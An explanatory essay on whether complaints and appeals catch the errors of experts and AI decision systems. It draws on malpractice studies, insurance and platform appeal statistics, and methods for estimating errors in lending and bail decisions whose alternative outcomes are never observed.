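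Unusual kinds of error may be the hardest to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of those that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players may also have had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, but a reviewer is just as unfamiliar with a mistake that no AI system has made before.

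Even at full strength, the effect that Wolfe and colleagues found would matter little in the million-decision example. Reviewers who missed 30% of the 200 justified complaints would correct 140 wrong decisions instead of 186. That difference of 46 is small compared with the 800 wrong decisions that drew no complaint.

Reviewers could do more harm by upholding complaints about correct decisions. If they uphold just 1% of the 19,980 such complaints, they create about 200 new wrong decisions while correcting 140, so there would be fewer wrong decisions without review. If the AI system's error rate were 10%, reviewers who wrongly upheld the same 1% would create 180 wrong decisions while correcting more than 18,000. As the AI system improves, reviewers have to get better at leaving correct decisions alone.

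### Why low precision may be worth paying for

People are still better off with a more accurate system, even though a smaller share of complaints about it are justified. When the error rate in the example falls from 10% to 0.1% and the catch rate stays at 20%, the number of wrong decisions that nobody complains about falls from 80,000 to 800, so a person's chance of suffering an uncaught error is a hundred times lower.

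The total cost of handling complaints also falls, from £1.9 million to about £1 million if each review costs £50. Only the cost per wrong decision found rises, from £95 to about £5,000. That is poor value if the typical error is a £30 overcharge, but worth paying if the typical error is a missed cancer.

Medicine routinely accepts such trade-offs. American states test newborns for congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder that can cause a fatal loss of salt. *Newborn Screening Protocols and Positive Predictive Value for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Speiser, Chawla and colleagues, 2020) reports figures from 17 states for 2017. Laboratories screened 1,564,756 babies and flagged 3,217, and doctors confirmed the disorder in 93 of those flagged. Only about 3% of the alarms were correct, yet the screening is compulsory throughout the country. The paper cites an estimate that, before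 screening was introduced, about 4% of affected babies died, which would be about four of the 93. Screening also has other benefits, such as shorter hospital stays and fewer learning disabilities.

*Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics* rejects the trade. It argues that true alarms should outnumber false ones in every such test, because ruling out a disease can take specialists months or years, and there are too few specialists. The disagreement is largely about the second check. A baby with a mildly raised result usually has another blood test. Low precision is much easier to defend when the next step is that quick and reliable than when each alarm starts a long investigation.

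Complaints about AI decisions, such as refused loans, often have no second check as good as a blood test. Newborn screening also misses a much smaller share of cases. Even in Colorado, the first blood test missed 28% of cases, while complainants in the example miss 80% of the errors. Newborn screening is therefore a good precedent for tolerating false alarms, but it doesn't justify missing so many errors.

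### When having fewer errors is not enough

The argument so far counts every error equally, but the errors that remain may be the worst ones. Suppose a hospital's AI system improves mainly by eliminating small mistakes, and the 1,000 mistakes that remain each do 100 times as much harm as the average mistake did before. The total harm is unchanged. Reading a hundred complaints to find one error becomes more worthwhile, but the 800 errors that draw no complaint are no longer tolerable. The most serious errors may even draw fewer complaints than the rest, because a patient who has died can't complain, though her relatives may.

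Who suffers the errors also matters. If a million people each get one decision a year and the errors fall at random, an error rate of 0.1% gives each person about a 1% chance of a wrong decision over ten years. But software can make the same mistake about the same people every time. For example, it might be unable to match hyphenated surnames to tax records, and so wrongly refuse the same 1,000 applicants every year. The overall error rate is still 0.1%, but for these people it is 100%. A reviewer who treats each of their complaints as a one-off will also underestimate the chance that it is justified, because all of them are.

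A falling catch rate matters less where few people complained in the first place. The number of uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *t*)*N*. In the last row of the table, a fall in *t* from 20% to zero raises that number only from 800 to 1,000, still far below the original 80,000. The danger is greater where people used to catch nearly everything. If a coding assistant gets 1% of its answers wrong and its users notice 90% of the errors, 1,000 errors go uncaught in a million answers. If the error rate then halves, but users relax and notice only 70% of the errors, the number rises to 1,500.

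In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of relaxation among 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some visibly failed a check, and some contained a defect that the check didn't catch. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It also calls for caution because participants caught 39% of the hidden defects they met before the visible failure, and it is odd that one correct task afterwards should lower that to 9%. The evidence that participants didn't know when they had failed is stronger. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden defect remained.

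A low catch rate can also make errors more common again. Shavell's point that the threat of appeal makes decision-makers more careful applies to companies too. If customers have stopped complaining because a system is usually right, the company has less reason to keep it accurate and may be slow to notice when an update makes it worse.

Managers can do further damage if they judge the value of reviews by the overturn rate. Suppose a bank starts with an error rate of 10% and is willing to pay for about two reviews for each mistake found. Once the error rate falls to 0.1%, finding one mistake takes about 100 reviews. Reviewing fewer complaints would not meet the bank's standard, because it would also find fewer mistakes. The bank would have to close its complaints desk, leaving the 200 people with justified complaints without a remedy.

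Charging for complaints can raise the overturn rate, but it also keeps out justified complaints. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In April 2025 it began charging professional representatives, who bring complaints for customers, £250 for each case after their first ten each year, with £175 refunded if it upheld the complaint. Its *Charging professional representatives* compares the first year of charging with the year before, excluding motor finance commission cases. Cases from representatives fell from 85,230 to 7,117, and the share upheld rose from 25% to 37%.

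Applying those percentages to all the cases gives about 21,000 upheld complaints before the charge and 2,600 after it. These estimates are crude because representatives had abandoned or withdrawn a third of the earlier cases and 38% of the later ones were still open. Complaints that consumers brought directly rose by almost 22,000, but the share upheld fell from 35% to 30%, so they don't seem to have replaced the lost upheld complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service concludes that the charge is working as intended, though representatives told it that they were dropping lower-value cases and that some vulnerable customers won't complain without their help.

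It is also easy to lower an overturn rate without improving any decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from the social media company Meta, suggest comparing the number of reversals with the total number of decisions instead. In their example, a platform removes a million posts, aims to get at most 3% of removals wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal after reviewing the same evidence by the same standard. If those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. This holds even if nine in ten appeals were unfounded.

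The comparison can show that a platform has made too many errors, but never that it has made few enough. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can avoid a bad result by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. A budget tied to the overturn rate could have this effect without anyone intending it. Overworked reviewers reject complaints they would have upheld with more time, the overturn rate falls, and the lower rate becomes a reason to cut their time again. Managers could check for this by having someone with enough time re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints.

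## How well have lay complaints tracked the errors of experts and automated systems?

To measure what share of errors complaints catch, researchers have to find the wrong decisions that nobody complained about. They have come closest in medicine, where patients have long sued doctors whose decisions they could not judge.

### Few negligent injuries lead to a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study estimated how often treatment harmed patients in New York State's hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 randomly chosen records for signs of harm, and two doctors separately assessed each record the screeners flagged. The doctors called an injury negligent if it came from care below the standard expected of physicians in that community. From this sample, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that negligent care injured 27,179 of the 2.67 million patients discharged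 that year, or about 1%.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the study's full sample of 31,429 patients with malpractice claims from across the state. Of the 280 patients with a negligent injury, 8 had made a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

Most claims did not concern negligent injuries, so simply counting claims makes patients look much better at catching negligence than they were. Patients in the state made 3,570 claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries, which would be a catch rate of 13% if every claim had concerned such an injury. *An "Epidemic" of Medical Malpractice?*, a critique by Anderson, a doctor who chaired a malpractice insurance company, breaks down the 47 claims that the researchers found among the first 30,195 records.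 The reviewing doctors saw no injury from treatment in 26 of them, injury without negligence in 13, and negligence in 8, so the precision was 17%.

Patients who claimed were still far more likely than patients in general to have suffered a negligent injury. Among all 30,195 patients, the odds of a negligent injury were 280 to 29,915, or about 1 to 107. Among those who claimed, the odds were 8 to 39, or about 1 to 5, which is about 22 times higher. The weighted figures give a rise of about 13-fold and a precision of about 12%. Both estimates depend on only eight claims that matched a negligent injury, so the true rise could easily be half or twice as large, but even half would be well above chance. Most claims failed to match a negligent injury largely because such injuries were rare.

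Some of the patients who didn't claim had little to gain from it. Anderson points out that more than half of all treatment injuries, negligent or not, were minor, with the patient recovering within a month, and that others happened to people who were already dying. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Brennan and colleagues found that more severe injuries were more likely to be due to negligence.

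### What if the reviewing doctors were wrong?

Anderson's main objection is that the doctors could not reliably recognise negligence. They were not necessarily specialists in the treatment they judged, they often disagreed, and an injury counted as negligent if their average rating was "more likely than not". When a second team reassessed 318 of the records, it found about as many injuries as the first team, but not in the same patients.

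An invented example shows how such disagreement would distort the results. Suppose doctors negligently injured 300 patients in the sample, and 30 of those patients filed claims. If the reviewers recognised only half of the negligent injuries and mistakenly saw negligence in 130 other records, they would count 280 negligent injuries, close to the true number. But only about 15 of the 30 justified claims would be among them. The reviewers would measure a catch rate of about 5% instead of the true 10%, and half of the justified claims would look groundless.

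Anderson uses the disagreements to argue that the study exaggerated negligence. He also says that its findings, including the one that most claims had no basis, "make an excellent case for tort reform", meaning limits on lawsuits. But the same reviewers decided which claims had a basis. If they were as unreliable as he says, considerably more of the patients' claims may have had a basis than the study found.

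### Most claims that reach an insurer involve an error

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) started from claims instead of patients. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, they had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers worked in the relevant specialty and spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They rated the evidence that an error had caused the injury from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as an error.

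| What the reviewers found | Claims | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury caused by an error | 889 | 653 (73%) | 236 (27%) |
| An injury without an error | 515 | 145 (28%) | 370 (72%) |
| No injury | 37 | 6 (16%) | 31 (84%) |

(The table leaves out nine claims that concerned only a failure to obtain informed consent and two that the reviewers could not judge.)

About 62% of these malpractice claims involved an error. Insurers and courts, which review such complaints, paid 56%. The percentages are close only because mistakes in both directions partly cancelled out, with 236 patients receiving nothing despite an error and 151 receiving money without one.

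The doctors who reviewed the files could see whether each claim had been paid. The researchers told them to ignore this, but a large payment may still have made an error seem more likely. If so, payment tracked errors less well than the table suggests. Claims were also a slow and expensive way to find errors. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and for every dollar that patients received, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other costs.

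### Why the two studies disagree

The gap between 17% and 62% precision is too large to be due to chance. With only 47 claims, random variation could have produced anything from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewers in the later study read the medical records and everything the insurer had collected while the claim was open, whereas the Harvard reviewers had only the hospital record. If a doctor missed a diagnosis in the hospital and the patient fell ill again only after going home, that record might not have shown the error. The later reviewers also looked for errors rather than negligence, which may have made some claims easier to accept, although Studdert and colleagues say that even experts have trouble explaining the difference.

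The claims also differed. Studdert and colleagues chose four areas of medicine that produce most malpractice claims, and counted only written demands for compensation. About 80% of the claims involved a death or a significant or major disability. Obvious, serious mistakes may be easier for patients to recognise and reviewers to confirm.

Lawyers also keep many weak claims from being filed. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the compensation, so they earn nothing from a case they lose. At the standard fee of 35%, the average payments in the later study imply that a lawyer could expect about $134,000 from a claim involving an error and about $31,000 from one without, after allowing for the chance of losing. A lawyer who could tell the two apart would turn down any claim without an error that cost more than $31,000 to pursue. Shavell described the same kind of screening by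 cost for appeals, except that here the lawyer does it for the patient. But lawyers also screened claims in New York in 1984, so screening can explain the gap between the studies only if it had become stricter, which neither study measured.

Lawyers also seem to have had trouble telling claims that involved an error from those that didn't. In the later study, the two groups were closely alike in type of case and severity of injury. If lawyers had knowingly taken weak cases for the chance of a large payout, the claims without an error should have involved unusually serious injuries. Studdert and colleagues conclude that patients and their lawyers often can't work out what happened until a claim gives them access to documents and experts. So for many patients, making a claim was a way to find out whether there had been an error.

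### Errors that hospital staff did not report

A low catch rate would matter less if hospitals themselves found the errors that complaints miss. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* (Vetrugno, Foti and colleagues, 2022) compared patients' claims with staff reports at a large teaching hospital in Rome. The number of claims about events in each quarter of 2020 and 2021 was only weakly related to the number of staff reports, although eight quarters are too few to establish much.

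The individual cases are more useful. The hospital learned through claims of several falls in its emergency department that staff had not reported, and it then made improvements. Surgeons had not reported some bowel perforations during keyhole surgery, probably because they regarded them as a known complication. Two patients discovered that surgeons had left objects in their abdomens only when they had later operations at other hospitals. They complained three and five years after the original operations. So patients' claims can reveal errors that experts overlook or no longer regard as errors, even though claims miss most negligent injuries. In the two cases of objects left behind, however, another surgeon had to find the evidence.

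Compensation records are a poor guide to how often surgical errors happen. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined American payment reports about objects left inside patients, wrong procedures, and procedures on the wrong patient or body part. The number of reports fell by an average of 4.1% a year between 2004 and 2025. Bettis and colleagues warn against concluding that these errors became rarer at the same rate, because the data bank records an error only if somebody pays compensation for it, typically three years later.

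### How often appeals against insurers and platforms succeed

Nobody has published a study like Harvard's, on a similar scale, for automated decisions, but many more people appeal against these decisions. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide US public health insurance for older people. These insurers often require doctors to get their approval before treating a patient, and some use AI to review the requests.

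According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reviewed. Appeals therefore changed roughly 380,000 decisions, about 9% of all denials.

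KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This doesn't show that the rate fell, because the new figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and weights insurers by number of members rather than appeals.

In the European Union, social media platforms must let users appeal against decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission has reported how many appeals succeed but not what share of decisions users appeal against. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million decisions that eight large platforms had logged in an official database in the second half of 2025. The Commission counted 165 million appeals over two years, or about 41 million per half-year, so a rough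 estimate is that users appeal against 6.5% of decisions.

The true share is probably lower. The Commission's figure may include appeals on other platforms, and some platforms did not log all their decisions. For example, YouTube logged about 170,000 actions that it took on its own initiative against users' content, but gave the number as 30 million in its report.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
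|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Denials in privately run Medicaid plans, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Denials in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Denials in traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% |
| EU platforms' moderation decisions, first two years | Probably a few per cent | 30% |

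(Medicaid is the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and traditional Medicare is run by the government itself.)

None of these figures separates decisions made by software from decisions made by people. The platforms' own records of automation are also confusing. TikTok marked 91% of its logged decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs that way, although their reports described extensive automated moderation. The table therefore can't show whether people spot software's errors better or worse than human ones.

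### What an overturn rate cannot show

The 81% in the first row of the table covers only the Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed. Nobody reviewed the other 88.5% of denials. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, about 9% of all denials were certainly wrong, about 2% were certainly right, and the rest could be either. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anything from 9% to 98%.

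People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the denials they appeal are not typical. In traditional Medicare, patients or providers appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, and won 64% of the time. They appealed almost 20% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26% of the time. One explanation is that only people with very good cases bothered to appeal about equipment. But a low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. Of the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared in 2024, Kaiser had both the smallest share of denials appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51%.

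An appeal can also succeed because the reviewer sees evidence that the first decision-maker did not. If a doctor asks for a scan but forgets to attach the patient's notes, the insurer may reasonably refuse, then approve the scan once the notes arrive. The refusal was correct on the evidence available, even though the patient needed the scan. KFF mentions missing documents as a possible reason for the high overturn rates, but the insurers did not have to report why they had changed their minds. Doctors can also file these appeals, and a doctor who ordered a treatment knows why the patient needs it, so the success of such appeals is weak evidence of how well patients recognise errors on their own.

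Reviewers' incentives also affect the result. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such rule, and their overturn rates are lower. Government inspectors have suggested, according to KFF, that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know someone will check. That is plausible, but it can't be the only reason for high overturn rates, because UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed Medicaid denials without automatic outside review.

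A high overturn rate is also compatible with a low error rate if users are much more likely to appeal wrong decisions than correct ones. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok each reported that 96% to 98% of what their automated systems flagged broke the rules. Those figures could be accurate even though platforms reverse 30% of the decisions that users appeal. However, the platforms calculated the figures themselves, so their accuracy is uncertain.

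### One set of cases, three overturn rates

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714 after reviewing the content. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

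The centre's reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases they could examine. Including default decisions, users won 88% of cases, but the centre found an actual mistake in only 17% of all the cases it decided. These differences matter most for suspended accounts, which made up most of the default decisions. The centre saw the content behind a suspension in fewer than 150 cases, and it overturned only about a third of those suspensions. Winning by default may not help the user much, because the centre's decisions are not binding.

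Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59% (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). The platforms may have become worse at moderation, but the rise could also reflect a change in what people complained about. Fraud and scams became the largest subject of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. In the earlier period, the centre had overturned 80% of the decisions to leave reported scams online, though there were only 45. More complaints about scams would have raised the overall rate even if the platforms had made the same mistakes as before.

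These scam disputes also differ from complaints about a refused loan or a removed post, because the people complaining want the platform to act against someone else. Disputes about content that a platform had left up made up 39% of the centre's eligible cases in the year to March 2026. Of the decisions it reviewed, the centre overturned 63% of those to leave content up and 52% of those to remove it. Unlike complaints about loans, complaints about posts can reveal both kinds of error, because the people harmed by each kind can see the decision.

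The numbers are likely to change again soon. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users had to click between 11 and 20 times to report illegal content on Facebook or Instagram. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to cut this to two clicks and make decisions simpler to challenge. If more people complain in 2027 and a different share of them succeed, that alone will not show that Meta's moderation has changed.

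### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

The Harvard study is the best available evidence that people can notice some errors by experts they don't understand. The result doesn't depend on the expert being human. If an AI system recommended a treatment and the patient woke up with an injury, the patient would have the same reasons to suspect a mistake, and probably the same reasons not to pursue it.

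But errors by a very capable system may be rarer than negligence was in New York. If only 0.1% of its decisions were wrong, and a complaint still raised the odds of an error 13-fold to 22-fold, only 1% to 2% of complaints would be justified. Complaints might also be less informative than that. Surgical errors can leave visible injuries, whereas a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may notice nothing unusual. The applicant's loss would also rarely be large enough to interest a lawyer working for a share of the compensation, so nobody would filter out the weaker complaints.

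The reviewers are a bigger difference. Studdert and colleagues could ask surgeons to judge surgeons. A second reviewer independently checked a sample of files, and agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers scored 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses, where they had to decide what a competent doctor should have concluded from the information available. Many decisions by AI systems are more like diagnoses than operations. If a system becomes better at such decisions than any human specialist, reviewers may find it even harder to agree on whether it made a mistake.

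Reviewers also need the evidence. A hospital keeps a detailed record of each patient's treatment, and an American malpractice claim gives the patient's lawyer a way to obtain it. People appealing against a platform have had less access to evidence. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content it needed for its reviews, and received two.

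## How can anyone check a decision whose alternative never happened?

When Google doesn't hand over a post that Appeals Centre Europe needs for a review, the post still exists, and a reviewer who obtained it could settle the dispute. A refused borrower who says she would have repaid the loan has a harder task. She never got the loan, so there is no record that could prove her right.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each person has two potential outcomes, one for each possible decision about her, and the effect of the decision is the difference between them. But only one decision is made, so only one outcome occurs. In one of his examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her teachers can see how well she does in the final test, but not how well she would have done after a year of the usual lessons.

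A bank knows this much about four loan applicants:

| Applicant | Outcome if the bank lends | Outcome if the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (approved) | Repays | Never happened |
| Ben (approved) | Defaults | Never happened |
| Carla (refused) | Never happened | Has no loan |
| Dev (refused) | Never happened | Has no loan |

Suppose the bank refused loans to Carla, who would have repaid, and Dev, who would have defaulted. The bank was wrong only about Carla, but their rows in the data are identical. If both complain, each will say they would have repaid, and neither can prove it.

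Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both usually rest on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to treat two situations as so alike that one can stand in for the other. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off assumes she has seen the same room lit and unlit, and she is almost certainly right. If another bank lent to Carla and she repaid, she could argue similarly, but the first bank could answer that the other loan was smaller or that she was earning more by then. The other way is to estimate an average over many people. An average can show that a bank refuses too many good borrowers, but it can't show that Carla is one of them.

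### Errors that only one decision can reveal

People learn some facts no matter what they decide. If an AI system advises a town to evacuate because a river will flood, the river rises or stays low whether or not people leave. Residents will find out if an evacuation was needless, and also if the system failed to predict a flood.

A lender finds out whether someone will repay a loan only by granting it, and bail decisions have the same problem. An American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether he will come back to court. If the judge releases him and he disappears, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In machine learning, a label is the known outcome of a past case, and here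 the judges' own decisions determine which cases have one.

The missing labels can leave the number of mistakes very uncertain. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants, and 10 of the 70 fail to return. The judges have made at least 10 mistakes. Detaining someone who would have returned is also a mistake, and that could be true of none, some or all of the 30 detained defendants, so the total could be anywhere from 10 to 40. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for algorithms and reaches a single figure only by adding assumptions.

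This also gives judges a reason to be too strict. Newspapers may report a release that goes wrong, while a needless detention leads only to a complaint that nobody can verify. The garage that fitted unnecessary engines had a similar incentive.

Lenient decisions can also hide errors. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem arises especially where organisations screen people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child protection, where officials see whether a child ends up in foster care only if they investigated the case. If they wrongly dismiss a report, they may never learn that the child is in danger, and a young child is unlikely to complain.

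For other decisions, no later event shows whether the decision was right. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a school that accuses a student of cheating. She either cheated or didn't, but neither failing her nor passing her will reveal which. Bail decisions partly share this problem because courts record re-arrests rather than crimes. If a released defendant commits a crime without being caught, the release will look correct.

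### Why a better model can make complaints harder to prove

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 people, 300 of whom would have repaid. In 200 of those 300 cases, the software misjudged the evidence, perhaps by giving too little weight to a steady income from self-employment. In the other 100, everything in the file suggested the applicant would default. A skilled reviewer could find the flaw in any of the 200 cases, so two-thirds of the people wrongly refused could in principle successfully challenge the refusal using the evidence in their file.

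Now the bank installs a better model, which approves those 200 applicants and still refuses the other 100. This is a gain, because fewer people are wrongly refused. But the evidence supports each of the remaining refusals, as it did the refusal of the future lottery winner, so all 100 people could complain truthfully and still lose.

A more capable system may also shrink this group, because it can take in more evidence about each applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model that makes the best possible use of extra evidence will, on average, make no more wrong decisions than a model without it. But if a reviewer who is less capable than the system thinks the file supports a loan, she may have found a flaw or missed a pattern that the model used correctly.

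It is also hard to establish that the new model is better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, argues that the core problem is that evaluators have to rely on data from the decision system they want to improve. Lenders, for example, usually test a model on loans they have already made. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, warn that this makes the model look better than it is, because the previous model had already rejected the applicants it scored as riskiest.

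### Lending to some refused applicants at random

The most direct way to check is to make the missing outcome happen. A bank that refuses 10,000 people could pick 100 of them at random and lend to them anyway. If 30 repay, then about 3,000 of the refusals (30%) were probably wrong. Allowing for chance, the true figure is likely to be between about 2,100 and 3,900. A random audit wouldn't show whether someone like Carla would repay, because an auditor who rechecks the decision sees only what the bank saw in her file.

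Few lenders have approved loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on small loans approved this way, and they knew of only one earlier group of studies with similar data. They used the random loans to check methods of guessing how refused applicants would have behaved. Adding such guesses to a model's training data improved the model only modestly. Estimating the model's accuracy more realistically helped more. When they used the better estimate to decide what share of applicants to accept, profits rose by about 8%.

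Random lending costs the bank money, though, and defaults may damage the borrowers' credit records. In the invented example, 70 of the 100 borrowers default. Measuring the error rate also becomes more expensive as the model improves. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain one good borrower on average, and the bank would have to make thousands of bad loans to measure the rate accurately. The result helps the other 9,900 people only if the bank changes its policy. Carla can now say that 30% of people like her would have repaid, but a bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment would still refuse her.

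Random reversals are harder to justify when other people bear the risk, as they would if courts released suspects by lottery. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead randomised whether judges received advice. Judges there choose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit before going free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In a randomly chosen half, the judge received a recommendation based on a risk score, which a formula calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history.

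They couldn't see how defendants on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so they couldn't count anyone's errors, but they could still compare errors. In an invented example where the only choice is to detain or release, there are two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Each contains an unknown number *W* who would behave well if released, but random selection makes *W* about the same in both groups.

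| | Released and behaved | Released and offended | Wrongly detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges without advice** | 600 | 100 | *W* − 600 |
| **Judges with advice** | 630 | 90 | *W* − 630 |

Whatever *W* is, the advice prevents 30 wrongful detentions and 10 wrongful releases. In Dane County, the real recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' error rate. Following the recommendations without a judge tended to be worse, partly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The score was far simpler than current AI, so this finding may not apply to current systems. Researchers could still use the same design to test whether any system's advice reduces human errors, though they would not learn which defendants the judge decided wrongly.

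### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Randomised trials are rare, but courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so different judges see similar defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the differences between judges in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 70, of whom 10 fail to return to court. Researchers use an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, then remove the 20 ranked riskiest. If 7 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge with the same number of releases. The outcomes for those 70 are known because the lenient judge released all 90. Kleinberg and colleagues also compared judges with an algorithm at equal release rates in a 2018 study of bail.

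Contraction can test an algorithm that would detain more people than the lenient judge did, but not a decision to release any of the 10 people that judge detained. To learn about such people, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. They don't need to find such a judge, because they can extend the trend from real ones. Suppose judges who release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants see 12%, 14% and 16% of those they release miss court or commit a crime. If the trend continues, the figure for a judge who released everyone would be 20%.

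That figure lets us estimate the hidden errors. Out of 100 defendants, 20 would offend or miss court if released. The judge who releases 80 sees about 13 of those 80 do so, which leaves about 7 among the 20 detained. The other 13 detained defendants would have done neither, so about two-thirds of this judge's detentions were wrong.

Arnold and colleagues applied the approach to New York City and found that a machine learning algorithm would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data did not include race. In related work on judges' decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to how judges treated defendants rather than to differences in risk. No single complaint could have established either result, but the results don't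 help an individual Black defendant prove that he would have returned to court.

Comparisons like these can also mislead if judges differ in skill as well as strictness. In an example from *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, each judge hears the cases of 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge holds 590 people liable, of whom 570 were negligent and 20 were careful. Another holds 510 liable, of whom 330 were negligent and 180 were careful. A researcher who saw only the totals and assumed that the judges differed only in strictness would think they disagreed about 80 people, when they must disagree about at least 400. Arnold and colleagues don't need to assume that judges differ only in strictness, but they do need to assume that the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judge.

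AI could make it impossible to compare strict and lenient decision-makers. If every court followed the same system with the same threshold, no judge would be more lenient than another. Banks that use different systems would still vary somewhat in strictness, but less if they all bought their software from one company.

### Comparing similar people

A bank can also estimate a missing outcome from applicants to whom it did lend. If 85% of approved borrowers with Carla's income, debts and payment history repaid, perhaps she had an 85% chance too. This estimate is unreliable if the bank refused her for a reason that the comparison leaves out. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who reject applicants with a court judgment against them even if the software gave them a good score. Approved borrowers who otherwise look like these applicants have no such judgment, so those borrowers were probably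 more likely to repay. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) describes the same difficulty with bail. A judge may release defendants whose demeanour seems responsible, and they may be more likely to return to court, but court records don't describe demeanour.

An AI system that decides only from recorded data avoids this difficulty, because researchers can compare people on everything it used. But software with a fixed threshold gives the same answer to everyone with the same data, so if it refused Carla, it also refused everyone whose data matched hers, and researchers have no approved applicant like her to compare. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can reach a single figure only by assuming that the recorded data capture everything relevant and that people of every type have some chance of either decision.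 A bank could still compare applicants just above and just below its threshold, but this would reveal little about someone far below it.

Ordinary people cannot run such studies, so they compare themselves with someone they know. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. The bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats much of a couple's property as shared. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also got far better terms than his wife. Within days, the bank re-reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

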